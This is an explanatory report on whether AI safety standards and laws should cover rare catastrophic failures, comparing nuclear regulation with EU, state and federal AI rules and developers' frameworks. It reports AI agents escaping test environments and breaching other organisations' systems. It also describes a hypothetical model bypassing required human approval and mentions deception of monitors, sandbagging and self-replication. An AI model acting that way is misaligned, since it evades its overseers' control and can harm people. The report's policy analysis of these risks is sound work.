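# Whether AI safety standards should require testing of low-probability catastrophic failures

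## What does it mean for a safety standard to leave out an unlikely catastrophe?

A safety standard sets out what a developer or manufacturer must do to show that a product is safe enough to use. Every standard covers some possible failures, by name or by general wording, and leaves out others, often because the people who wrote it thought them too improbable to justify the cost of addressing them. Nuclear regulators have worked with such exclusions for decades, and governments now have to decide whether standards for advanced AI systems may contain them too.

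In 2025, several AI companies tested new models before release to see whether a novice could use them to develop a biological weapon. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a synthesis of research on which more than 100 experts advised, says that the tests could not rule out meaningful help and that the companies released the models with additional safeguards. Nobody had shown whether such an attack was likely. A standard that covered only probable harms might have required nothing of these companies. If the standard had required them to rule out the worst case, they could not have released the models on that evidence.

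### The models, the catastrophes and the rules

The models in question are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, known as frontier models. They can write, program and answer expert questions across many fields, and most laws identify them by the computing power used to train them. Debate about catastrophe centres on three dangers: that a model helps someone make a biological weapon, that it carries out or assists a large cyberattack, and that its developer loses control of it.

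The word "failure" describes some of these dangers better than others. When a model gives an attacker a working recipe, it does what its user asked, and the safeguard around it fails. Loss of control is closer to a malfunction in the ordinary sense, since the system does something nobody asked for. Bengio and colleagues accordingly class biological weapons and cyberattacks under malicious use, and loss of control under malfunctions. A standard designed for only one of these categories can miss the other, because testing what a model can do on request gives little information about what it does unprompted.

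A public authority can penalise a company for falling short of a mandatory standard, whereas a company can rewrite its own voluntary framework. Twelve companies published or updated frontier safety frameworks in 2025, which describe how they plan to manage the risks of more capable models, and Bengio and colleagues found that most risk management remained voluntary.

California has combined the two. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act requires a large developer to write, publish and comply with its own framework, according to a California State Assembly analysis. The developer still chooses much of what goes into the framework. The California Legislature attached civil penalties, which the state's Attorney General enforces. At the federal level, the lawyer Jonathan Tam writes in *United States*, an overview from November 2026, that the administration favours voluntary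 safeguards, while several bipartisan bills would impose binding ones. None of the bills has become law.

### Risk as probability and severity

In safety engineering, risk is the combination of a harm's probability and its severity. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on how developers might argue that a frontier model is safe, uses this definition, which comes from an international guide for writers of safety standards. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Glossary of Risk-Related Terms in Support of Risk-Informed Decisionmaking* divides risk into three questions: what can go wrong, how likely it is, and what the consequences might be.

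The simplest way to combine the answers is to multiply them. Suppose that one kind of failure kills one person once a year, and that another kills 10,000 people once in 10,000 years:

- 1 death × 1 event per year = 1 expected death per year
- 10,000 deaths × 1/10,000 events per year = 1 expected death per year

The two failures have the same average death toll, but they look quite different to a regulator. Over 50 years, the first kills about 50 people and leaves 50 accidents to investigate, while the second has a 99.5% chance of never happening. Suppose the experts misjudged the second failure and it actually strikes once in 1,000 years. Its expected toll is then ten deaths a year, but there is still a 95% chance that 50 years pass without one. The regulator may not discover this mistake until the catastrophe happens, whereas frequent accidents would reveal a wrong estimate of the common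 failure fairly quickly.

Whether the two failures deserve equal treatment is a separate question. Someone who cares only about average harm would spend the same to prevent each. Someone else might spend more on the second, because a society recovers less easily from 10,000 deaths at once or because the estimate behind it is much weaker. The definition of risk allows either view, since it combines probability with severity but doesn't require multiplying them. Basing a standard on probability alone in effect decides the question, because the standard then includes the first failure and may leave out the second.

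A standard that leaves out a failure as "too unlikely" also needs some idea of how much risk is acceptable. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) contrasts two ways of setting that level. Established standards use explicit methods, such as the principle that an operator must reduce safety risks as low as reasonably practicable. Many frontier AI developers instead look at marginal risk, the difference in risk relative to a baseline, and they do not all choose the same baseline. A developer can then leave out a scenario because the model adds only slightly to an existing danger, largely regardless of how probable the scenario is. Another developer using a different baseline might include it.

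### The design basis and what lies beyond it

Nuclear regulation has the clearest vocabulary for what a safety standard leaves out. A plant's design basis is the set of events that the rules require it to be designed and shown to withstand. The NRC's online glossary entry *Design-basis accident* describes a postulated accident that a facility must withstand without losing the systems, structures and components that protect public health and safety. One argument for this approach is that a plant designed for all the worst credible accidents is also protected against every milder one. However, this protection extends only as far as the accidents that someone was willing to call credible.

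The industry calls accidents past that line beyond-design-basis accidents. NRC's *Beyond design-basis accidents* entry defines them as accident sequences that are possible but that designers did not fully consider because they judged them "too unlikely". The entry adds that analysts study them anyway, to understand fully what a design can withstand.

In this report, a severe accident is one worse than those in the design basis. Nuclear usage is a little narrower. The NRC's short entry *Severe accident* describes one that "may challenge safety systems at a level much higher than expected", and the longer NRC glossary reserves the term for beyond-design-basis accidents that significantly damage the reactor core. A plant may therefore have an accident beyond its design basis that isn't severe by the glossary's definition, if its safety margins are large enough to prevent such damage.

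No AI law yet uses a design basis in this strict sense, but any list of dangers that a developer must guard against works as one. Any catastrophe missing from the list is beyond the design basis.

### Three forms of exclusion rule

An exclusion rule is whatever in a standard takes a failure out of its scope. It can take three forms:

- A probability limit drops failures rarer than a stated rate. Under one US standard for nuclear risk assessment, analysts may drop some initiating events that occur less than once in ten million years.
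- Foreseeability wording limits duties to risks that a competent person could be expected to anticipate. A draft federal bill from the AI company Anthropic would let the government block a model only over a "foreseeable", near-term risk.
- A closed list names the scenarios that count. Reactor designers must show that a plant survives specified accidents, such as a break in the largest pipe connected to the reactor vessel.

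The nuclear probability limit is stricter than it looks. According to the NRC glossary, it applies to probabilistic risk assessment, which estimates how often accidents occur by combining the probabilities of the failures that lead to them. The once-in-10,000-years failure in the example above would be a thousand times too frequent to leave out. Even below the limit, analysts must keep the most severe events, meaning any that would rupture the reactor vessel or open a path for radioactive material around the containment building.

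Aviation uses a similar limit, a probability of catastrophic failure below one in a billion per flight hour. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) treats that figure as a target for the safety argument rather than a direct measurement. For AI, a probability limit makes sense only where someone can defend an estimate of the probability. A scenario may seem unlikely because good evidence shows that it is rare or because nobody has good evidence about it. A rule that does not separate these cases will exclude some failures out of ignorance.

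A standard that covers "foreseeable" failures needs no number, and its coverage can expand as knowledge grows. But a developer may not learn what it should have foreseen until a court decides, after the harm. A closed list is much easier to check, because an engineer can work through every entry. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Accidents and Transients* gives other entries from the nuclear list, including the ejection of a control rod and the sudden seizure of the largest pump that moves water through the core. However, such a list leaves out anything its drafters did not think of.

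Real texts combine these forms of exclusion. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), a law firm's summary of the draft, says the government could block a model only over a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage, and only if the risk came from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model's escape from its developer's control. The draft therefore combines a foreseeability test, a closed list of causes and a minimum severity. These conditions limit only the government's power to block a model; the duty to test for serious risks is a separate provision.

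Voluntary frameworks also exclude some risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer that wants to avoid spreading its efforts across "a wide range of theoretical risks". The developer considers a catastrophe plausible only if someone can trace a causal pathway to it and define at least one threat scenario that can be simulated. The second condition excludes dangers that are hard to test, however probable they are.

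### Five duties inside the word "testing"

People who argue over whether a standard should require "testing" for a rare catastrophe often have different duties in mind. There are at least five such duties. The table applies them to one scenario, in which an AI agent (a model that carries out long tasks with software tools) escapes from the closed environment where its developer is evaluating it.

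| Duty | What it would require in this scenario |
|---|---|
| Identify the scenario | Write down that an agent might get out |
| Analyse its consequences | Work out which outside systems the agent could reach and what damage it could do there |
| Test for it | Give the agent an opportunity to escape under controlled conditions and record what it does |
| Design against it | Build the environment so that an attempt fails |
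| Prepare a response | Decide who watches for alarms, who can stop the run and whom to warn |

A standard can impose some of these without the others. Nuclear regulation does so for accidents beyond the design basis. The Electric Power Research Institute, an industry research body, notes in *Beyond Design Basis* that operators may analyse such events and plan additional mitigation, although the original design requirements did not fully account for them. Preparation has since become compulsory in the United States, where the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Mitigation of Beyond-Design-Basis Events* (2019) added it to the general regulations after the Fukushima accident of 2011. Plants must maintain the resources and procedures to cool the core and the spent fuel and to preserve the containment after an extreme event, according to the Southeast Compact Commission's *NRC to Issue Final Rule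 for Mitigating Severe Events at U.S. Reactors* (2019). An operator can meet that duty without knowing how probable the event is or causing a meltdown as a test.

For frontier AI, even the first duty is unsettled. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* finds it unclear which hazardous events a developer ought to identify. The last duty can also fail on its own. On 27 June 2026, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity, which responders traced to agents that were using an improvised message board to move through the network. On-call staff decided that the evaluation did not need to stop, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Weeks later, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The alarm had worked, but in hindsight OpenAI lacked a rule on when such an alarm must halt a run. A developer could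 write that rule without estimating the odds of a breach.

The duties also differ greatly in how much work they take. Writing a scenario down takes an afternoon, while designing against it may mean changing the whole product. So a regulator who finds that a direct test is impossible, or far too expensive for such an unlikely event, has not yet shown that the standard should ignore the event.

### Back-fitting

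Judgements about what is unlikely can change after a system is in use. New rules can then require added safeguards on systems that a regulator has already approved or a developer has already released, which is called back-fitting, or exempt those systems, which is called grandfathering.

The term "backfitting" comes from nuclear law. The section on backfitting in the Code of Federal Regulations covers changes to a plant's equipment, design and design approval. In the fuller text at FindLaw, it also covers changes to the procedures and organisation needed to run the plant, and either a new regulation or a new staff interpretation of an old one can trigger it. A federal appeals court struck down an earlier version of the rule in 1987 because it left unclear whether costs could be weighed against adequate protection of the public. The 1988 version excludes costs from decisions about adequate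 protection, according to a summary by the NRC.

When a safety standard leaves out an unlikely event, regulators may later require operators to prepare for it even at plants already approved, which is called a back-fit. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Mitigation of beyond-design-basis events*, which contains the post-Fukushima requirements, applies to every holder of an operating licence, including those whose reactors were approved long before. An AI developer could likewise have to address a scenario it had set aside if new evidence made it look more probable after millions of people had begun to use the model.

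### The dispute

Those who would let standards exclude remote catastrophes worry that speculative scenarios take attention from likelier ones and that early rules may be bad ones. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that acting too early can entrench interventions that do not work. Baker Botts also observes that the incidents AI companies have recently disclosed caused no widespread deaths and no damage above $1 billion. Opponents of exclusion reply that a short record without a catastrophe is weak evidence about rare events, and that waiting for conclusive data may mean waiting until a catastrophe happens. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* argues that the evidence required should grow with the severity of the outcome, and cites Bengio's appeal to precaution given the "extreme severity and unknown likelihood" of catastrophic risks. The two sides also disagree about who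 should decide which risks a standard leaves out. In November 2026, California's governor put forward recommendations under which the state would take over setting baseline standards from the companies and require independent testing throughout a model's training, development and deployment, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* notes that the recommendations are not binding until legislators act on them.

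## Which catastrophes do current AI laws cover, and which do they leave out?

None of the main AI laws sets a probability below which a developer may ignore a catastrophic failure. They limit their scope by covering only "foreseeable" risks, setting a minimum number of deaths, listing specific causes, or requiring that all the harm come from one incident. The European Union's AI Act covers a broad range of risks and requires developers to test for them. Laws in California, New York and Illinois cover a few kinds of very large disaster and let the developer choose the tests.

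### Foreseeable risks under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets one group of duties for AI systems in sensitive uses and another for the most capable general-purpose models. These duties take effect in stages. Article 3 defines risk as safety engineers do, as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity, so an improbable disaster is still a risk. Any exclusion of such disasters would have to come from another part of the Act.

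Article 9 applies to high-risk systems, which include AI that sorts emergency calls, screens job applicants or serves as a safety component in the electricity supply. Providers of these systems must identify and analyse "the known and the reasonably foreseeable risks" to health, safety and fundamental rights when people use the system as intended. They must also evaluate the risks of reasonably foreseeable misuse and any other risks that appear in data from actual use. Providers don't have to anticipate a failure that no competent provider could have foreseen, but they must evaluate it once the data reveal it.

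An unlikely failure can still be foreseeable, as a house fire is, so a provider that drops a scenario from its analysis merely because it is rare has misread Article 9 of the EU AI Act. The provider can still decide to accept the risk later, because Article 9 asks it to reduce risks until it judges the remainder acceptable, both for each hazard and for the system overall. The Act gives no figure for "acceptable", so two providers could estimate the same one-in-a-million chance of a disaster, and one might accept it while the other redesigned its product.

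Article 9 also covers only risks that a provider can reasonably reduce or eliminate through the system's design and development, or by giving users adequate technical information. This means providers don't have to fix problems they can't control. But the article can also leave out a severe danger that has no reasonable technical remedy, even though such a danger may be the best reason not to sell the system.

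The EU AI Act requires providers to test high-risk systems before they go on the market, against metrics and probabilistic thresholds that the providers choose in advance. A harmonised standard is supposed to supply the detail, and the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC have been drafting one on risk management, prEN 18228. Once the European Commission cites such a standard in the EU's Official Journal, the law presumes that a provider who follows it meets the requirements it covers. The work fell behind the Commission's original 2025 deadline, and in October 2025 the two bodies adopted exceptional measures to speed it up, aiming to have the main standards ready by the end of 2026. The residual risk that the final standard accepts could matter more in practice than the wording of Article 9, because few providers will want to devise their own method when following the standard gives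 them a presumption of compliance.

### Systemic risk and the Code of Practice

Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have separate duties under Article 55. The Act presumes a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the figure in the American laws. The developer must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it behave dangerously. It must also assess and mitigate systemic risks, which the Act defines as large-scale risks specific to the most capable models. The definition again refers to "reasonably foreseeable" effects, but it sets no minimum death toll and lists no causes.

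The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, turns these duties into working steps. It is voluntary, and a developer can use it to show that it complies with the Act. Its Safety and Security chapter names four systemic risks that every signatory must assess:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model
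- cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of people's beliefs or behaviour

The list of four risks is a minimum. Developers that sign also have to look for other systemic risks across the broad categories of public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole, so risks missing from the list can still be covered. However, developers run this search themselves, and one that finds no other risks has to analyse only the four.

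For each risk it identifies, the signatory writes scenarios describing how the harm could happen. It then gathers evidence, including from model evaluations, and estimates the harm's probability and severity. The Code asks for an "appropriate" number of scenarios at an appropriate level of detail. A signatory is most likely to miss a rare catastrophe when writing these scenarios, because it can assess loss of control carefully and still not describe the particular way it later happens.

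The signatory must then compare the results with acceptance criteria it set itself. These are risk tiers, which the Code requires developers to define at least partly by what a model can do. Developers must add a safety margin for the uncertainty in their assessments, and they may go ahead only if they find the risks acceptable. Defining tiers by capability helps with rare events because a developer can measure whether a model gives expert help with a pathogen much more easily than it can estimate how many people would misuse that help. The developer can therefore put safeguards in place without first having a credible probability estimate.

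### Models that stay inside the company

The AI Act mainly regulates models and systems that reach the market, and it exempts research, testing and development before that point. Under one of its recitals, the explanatory passages that precede the articles, a developer's duties should not apply to a model it uses only for internal processes, as long as these are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. But under the next sentence of the recital, models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant obligations, which makes it unclear whether the exception covers them.

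A developer that builds a powerful model and uses it only for its own research can therefore argue that much of the Act does not apply. This gap matters most for loss of control, because a model can escape from a test environment without ever being on sale, and a developer may give an internal model more computing power and fewer restrictions than a model it offers to customers. The American laws are clearer, since all of them cover risks from a developer's own use of its models.

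### Four conditions in California's SB 53

California enacted its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, in September 2025. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the statute in an online collection of AI laws, shows how much work a single definition does. A risk counts as "catastrophic" only if it meets four conditions at once:

- It is "foreseeable and material".
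- The model would materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage.
- The harm would arise from a single incident.
- In that incident, the model would do one of three things. It would give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. Or it would act without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack or, for a human, to murder, assault, extortion or theft. Or it would evade the control of its developer or user.

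SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk requires both a large harm and a listed cause. Summaries can make the definition look wider. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, for example, lists the death toll alongside the causes as though any one of them were enough.

The Act does not define "foreseeable" or "material". A disaster can be foreseeable even if it is improbable, as a house fire is, so low probability is more likely to affect whether a risk counts as "material". A developer could argue that a one-in-a-million risk is too small to be material, and critics could answer that a risk of 10,000 deaths is material at almost any probability. The developer makes this judgement first, when it writes its safety framework.

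SB 53's list of causes excludes some disasters, however likely they are. Suppose a criminal gang uses a model to write software that shuts down a hospital network, and more than 50 patients die. The clause on cyberattacks does not apply, because it covers only models acting without human oversight and the gang directed this attack. Or suppose a model that controls a chemical plant miscalculates a valve setting and releases a gas that kills 200 people. The death toll is four times the threshold, but the model did not help build a weapon, commit a listed crime or evade anyone's control. Other laws may cover both disasters, but SB 53 does not require an AI developer to assess either as a catastrophic risk.

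The Act also excludes three kinds of risk that would otherwise qualify: risk from information that is publicly available in substantially similar form from a source other than an AI model, risk from lawful activity of the federal government, and risk of harm from a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. The exclusion for public information is a version of the marginal-risk argument.

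State officials must reconsider every year which models and developers the law should cover, but this review does not include the law's definition of catastrophic risk.

### A published account of the developer's own tests

SB 53 does not prescribe any test. A large developer, meaning one with more than $500 million in annual revenue, must follow a framework that describes how it sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, checks whether its models reach them, applies safeguards and uses outside evaluators. When it releases a new model, it must publish summaries of its risk assessments and their results. About every three months, it must also send the state a summary of any assessment of risks from using its models internally.

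The law therefore makes a developer's own promises binding. A company breaks the law if it promises to test whether its model can help with biological weapons and then does not. But if its framework describes only a weak test for loss of control, the company may well comply by running that test. The main check on a poor framework is a ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which does not apply to reasonable statements made in good faith.

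Americans for Responsible Innovation argues in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the state has no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement depends on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. This criticism is especially strong for rare failures, because a company could skip testing for one and outsiders might never find out.

The case for the California approach starts from a lack of evidence. In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment study of how to implement SB 53, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) call the choice between acting too early and acting too late an "evidence dilemma". They think SB 53 eases this dilemma by producing evidence. The law relies on companies, which have most of the expertise, to design their own risk management and disclose the results, while public bodies check the claims. They also think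 this verification is incomplete, because California still needs a stronger system for evaluating models and better information on serious incidents.

SB 53 sets a much lower threshold for incident reports than for catastrophic risk. Developers must report a loss of control that causes a single death or injury. Even if no one is hurt, they must also report a model that deceives them to get around their monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. A state can learn about rare disasters from such warnings long before one happens, provided that developers notice the warnings and recognise what they mean.

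In 2025 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed a bill that would have the Department of Energy test the most powerful AI models before release. According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, participation would be mandatory, developers would hand over code and model weights on request, and the tests would assess the likelihood of dangers including loss of control, attacks on infrastructure and "scheming behavior". The department, rather than the developer, would decide what to test for.

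### Where New York and Illinois differ

The other two states copied California's definition of catastrophic risk almost word for word, including the single-incident requirement and the three causes. New York nearly adopted a narrower rule. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that an earlier version of the state's RAISE Act set a liability standard under which harm had to be a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities. Such a test can exclude an unlikely catastrophe even if everybody foresees it. The legislature replaced that text, and the governor signed the amended version on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amended law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

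The New York State Senate's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* sets somewhat stricter procedures than California's law. A large developer must describe "in detail" how it handles each part of its framework, while California requires it to describe only how it "approaches" each part. New York allows 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. It also bars large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file. New York's law is narrower in one respect, because a fall in the value of a company's shares does not count towards the $1 billion in damage. A stock market crash caused by a model would therefore not meet the threshold on its own.

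Illinois added a requirement for outside audits when its governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* calls it the first state law to mandate independent safety audits of frontier models. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* calls them "compliance audits", which is closer to the bill's wording. Under the engrossed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, an auditor examines each year whether the developer has substantially complied with the law's requirements, and assesses the developer's internal controls. The auditor can see unredacted documents and must have no financial interest in the company.

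Audits partly answer the complaint that nobody verifies compliance, but they do little about a catastrophe that a company's framework leaves out. An auditor can give a clean report to a company that ran every test it promised, even if the company never promised to test for the failure that later occurs.

### Weighing catastrophe against benefit in the FRONTIER Act

A federal bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), would give outside experts a wider task. Representative Jay Obernolte introduced it on 23 July 2026 with cosponsors from both parties, as Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports. In September it was still before the House committees, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026).

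The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) uses California's definition with a few changes. It adds help with a "cyber weapon" to the list of causes, so it could cover the gang in the hospital example. It also replaces "expert-level" assistance with assistance that "is not publicly available", which may include less sophisticated help. The harm still has to come from a single incident.

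The bill's larger change is to set a standard that developers' safeguards must meet. Companies with revenues above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years would have to hire a licensed independent verification organisation to judge whether their safeguards reach "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The verifier would report at least every six months. Fathom, an organisation that supports the bill, praises it for setting one public standard and holding both companies and verifiers to it.

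The bill defines acceptable mitigation as enough to ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and magnitude of both. An unlikely catastrophe stays in this calculation and counts for more as it becomes more severe. That is a real improvement on a test that excludes it at the start. But the standard can be lenient. Suppose a model carries a yearly chance of 1 in 10,000 of enabling an attack that kills 100,000 people, and that doctors who use the model save 500 lives a year:

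- Expected deaths from the attack: 100,000 × 1/10,000 = 10 a year
- Lives saved: 500 a year

If lives were the only consideration, the benefits would outweigh the risk fifty times over, even without safeguards. A rule that risks be as low as reasonably practicable would still require cheap precautions. The result also depends on the 1 in 10,000 estimate, which may be impossible to defend. If the true chance were 1 in 100, the expected toll would be 1,000 deaths a year and the model would fail. The bill doesn't set a method for estimating such probabilities, so each verification organisation would propose its own when it applied for a licence.

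It is also unclear whether companies would have to meet the standard. A verifier that found a company's safeguards inadequate would recommend corrections, and the company would have to reply in writing within 14 days and publish a redacted copy of the report. The bill sets penalties for failing to hire a verifier, give it access, respond or report, but none directly for leaving inadequate safeguards in place. It does require the Department of Commerce to write rules on when corrective action becomes mandatory. Unless those rules or an emergency order stopped it, a company could keep running a model that had failed its assessment.

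### Acting only on imminent danger

The bill allows the Secretary of Commerce to suspend or restrict a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The order can cover development and internal use as well as release. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office, a provisional order expires after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the Secretary makes a new finding. The developer can demand a hearing at which the Secretary must justify the order, and can then go to court.

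Anthropic's draft bill, which Politico revealed on 16 October 2026, would give the government a narrower power to block AI models. The draft is private, so outsiders know about it mostly from press reports. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, the government could block a model only if the danger was both foreseeable and imminent. The permitted grounds include biological weapons but not chemical, radiological or nuclear ones, which California's law covers. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI* reports that the Department of Commerce would have to ask a federal judge in Washington for the order, and that no other federal agency could halt a model on its own.

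The draft is also stricter than the state laws in that it includes a general duty to test, which they lack. The Business Times' *Anthropic pitches AI safety bill to lawmakers* reports that a company spokesperson told Bloomberg developers would also have to share the findings with the public. CNA quotes Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI as calling the proposal "pretty reasonable" but "weaker" than the FRONTIER Act. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block* adds that the thresholds are high and that Anthropic itself would be subject to the rules.

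An imminence test can miss a severe risk because the risk may never visibly become imminent. If a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of enabling an attack that kills 100,000 people, the expected toll is 100 deaths a year, but the chance of an attack on any given day is about 1 in 365,000. No official could honestly tell a judge that the attack was about to happen. By the time it was, the attacker might already have the information he needed, and suspending the model would be too late. An order to suspend a model may also fail after a loss of control, because the developer may be unable to shut down copies the model has made of itself on other computers.

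There are also good arguments for a narrow power. Suspending a widely used model would disrupt the work of people who had done nothing wrong, and almost any capable model could contribute to a disaster in some scenario. If a remote possibility were enough, an official could stop a company for political or commercial reasons and claim to be acting for safety. Anthropic has experienced a sudden intervention, when US export controls took its two most advanced models offline for nearly three weeks in June 2026. If officials must show a judge that a danger is near and where it comes from, the company has a specific claim to contest.

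The FRONTIER Act's coverage depends heavily on how a court would read "imminent", which the Act defines as a "present or impending" catastrophic risk. A lawyer could argue that a model in use today already presents a risk, even if the harm is years away and unlikely. That reading would exclude very little. But the ordinary meaning of "imminent" and the short duration of each order both suggest that Congress would mean near-term harm. CNA also reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned in September that a group of agents could take over "the entire internet" within six to 12 months. A court would have to decide whether a danger six months away is imminent, and whether it matters that experts disagree about its probability.

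An emergency power limited to imminent danger is easier to defend if another rule covers slower and less certain risks. The FRONTIER Act relies on the verifiers for this, while Anthropic's draft relies on mandatory testing and independent evaluators, who would have to report an "imminent enumerated risk" within 72 hours. The reported power to block a model does not apply if the model fails its tests but the danger is not yet imminent. Both bills would also override state laws on disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting, so states might no longer be able to add what the bills leave out.

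### One slow failure under each text

One example shows how differently these texts work. Suppose ambulance services in many cities use a frontier model to sort emergency calls. A dispatcher must approve any decision to lower a call's priority, but on rare occasions the model bypasses this step and lowers the priority itself. Each delay kills at most one patient, but over three years 300 people die. Before release, the developer had considered this failure and judged it very unlikely.

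The table gives the most natural reading of each text. It assumes that bypassing the dispatcher counts as evading the user's control, which a developer might dispute.

| Text | Must someone address the failure before release? | What decides it | After the deaths begin |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Yes, but the provider may accept the remaining risk | The failure is foreseeable, and sorting emergency calls is a listed use | The provider reports serious incidents and reviews the risk |
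| EU AI Act and Code of Practice, most capable models | Probably | Loss of control is a named risk, but the developer chooses the scenarios | The developer reports serious incidents |
| California, SB 53 | Probably not | The harm does not come from a single incident | The developer reports each death within 15 days |
| New York, RAISE Act | Probably not | Same as California | The developer reports each death within 72 hours |
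| Illinois, SB 315 | Probably not | Same as California; auditors check compliance only | The developer reports each death within 72 hours |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Probably not | Same single-incident condition | The developer reports any loss of control within 72 hours, even without injury |
| Anthropic's draft (power to block) | No | The danger is not imminent | The developer reports major incidents to the Department of Commerce |

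In the American rows, low probability is not the reason the failure is left out. The developer had foreseen the failure, and 300 deaths is six times the threshold. The failure is not covered because it kills people one at a time. If the same model had made the same error during a flood and 60 people had died in one night, the failure could have met every condition in SB 53.

None of the American statutes defines "incident" on its own, so a prosecutor might argue that one flaw in one model is a single incident however long it lasts. This argument is plausible when the fault has one clear cause, but weaker when the model fails for slightly different reasons in different cities. Either way, a developer deciding what to test before release has no strong reason to adopt the prosecutor's reading, because it would give the developer more work.

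Legislators had understandable reasons for the single-incident condition. Without it, a widely used product might cross the 50-death threshold through scattered accidents that ordinary liability law already handles, and every large developer would have to treat routine errors as catastrophes. Deaths spread over years are also harder to trace to a model, particularly among patients who were already seriously ill.

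Incident reports partly fill this gap, and the FRONTIER Act does the most to help. Its reporting duty begins when the developer loses control of the model, so the government could learn of the first bypass before anyone died. Under the state laws, the developer would ordinarily have to report only after a death or injury, and only if someone had connected the patient's death with the model. A legislature that wanted to cover slow failures before release could keep the threshold of 50 deaths but count all the harm caused by the same fault within a fixed period, such as a year. The ambulance model, at about 100 deaths a year, would then meet the definition, while unrelated accidents would remain under other laws.

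## What do AI developers' own tests leave out, and have such failures happened?

Most laws on frontier models let the developer choose the tests, so its own safety framework serves as the design basis. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic sets a probability below which it ignores a danger. They leave some dangers out for other reasons, including that nobody yet knows how to measure them. In 2026, models from both companies escaped their test environments and got into other organisations' computers, which gives some evidence about how much these omissions matter.

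### OpenAI's five criteria

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes how the company decides which dangers to test for and which safeguards a model needs. OpenAI tracks a capability most closely if it creates a risk that meets five criteria:

- **Plausible:** someone can identify a causal pathway from the capability to a severe harm.
- **Measurable:** OpenAI can build or adopt evaluations that closely track the potential for that harm.
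- **Severe:** the harm would kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.
- **Net new:** nobody could cause the same harm, at the same scale or cost, with the tools available in about 2021.
- **Instantaneous or irremediable:** people feel the harm at once, or no feasible measure could remedy it.

Three capabilities meet all five criteria: help with biological and chemical weapons, help with cyberattacks, and AI self-improvement, which means speeding up AI research. For each, OpenAI sets a "High" threshold and a "Critical" threshold for more dangerous levels of capability. A model that reaches High needs adequate safeguards before release, and a model that reaches Critical also needs them during development.

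A rare catastrophe can pass this filter, because even a one-in-a-million event can have a clear causal pathway. The severity criterion excludes far more than the laws do. A failure that killed 500 people would be ten times California's threshold but too small to count under OpenAI's framework. OpenAI says it set a high threshold so that the most severe risks get attention in proportion to their size, and that other parts of its safety work address smaller harms.

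OpenAI also used to track persuasion, but dropped it in 2025 on the grounds that the risks do not fit its definition of severe harm and that many of them need society-wide solutions. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz finds this unconvincing, since a danger can require a response from both society and the developer. He notes that OpenAI's earlier Critical threshold described content persuasive enough to make almost anyone act on a belief. No current model comes close to that, but the objection is a good one because a model that could do it might well cause severe harm.

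### Dangers without a test

OpenAI places five other capabilities in its "Research Categories". These are long-range autonomy, deliberate underperformance on tests (sandbagging), autonomous replication, undermining safeguards, and help with nuclear or radiological weapons. OpenAI promises to study how these capabilities could cause harm, work on ways to measure that harm, and publish summaries where feasible, but it does not set High and Critical thresholds for them.

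Autonomous replication is a model's ability to survive, copy itself, resist shutdown and acquire resources without human help, which is close to what most people mean by loss of control. The first version of OpenAI's framework included it in a tracked category, but OpenAI moved it out because the company's account of how the harm would happen was not mature enough.

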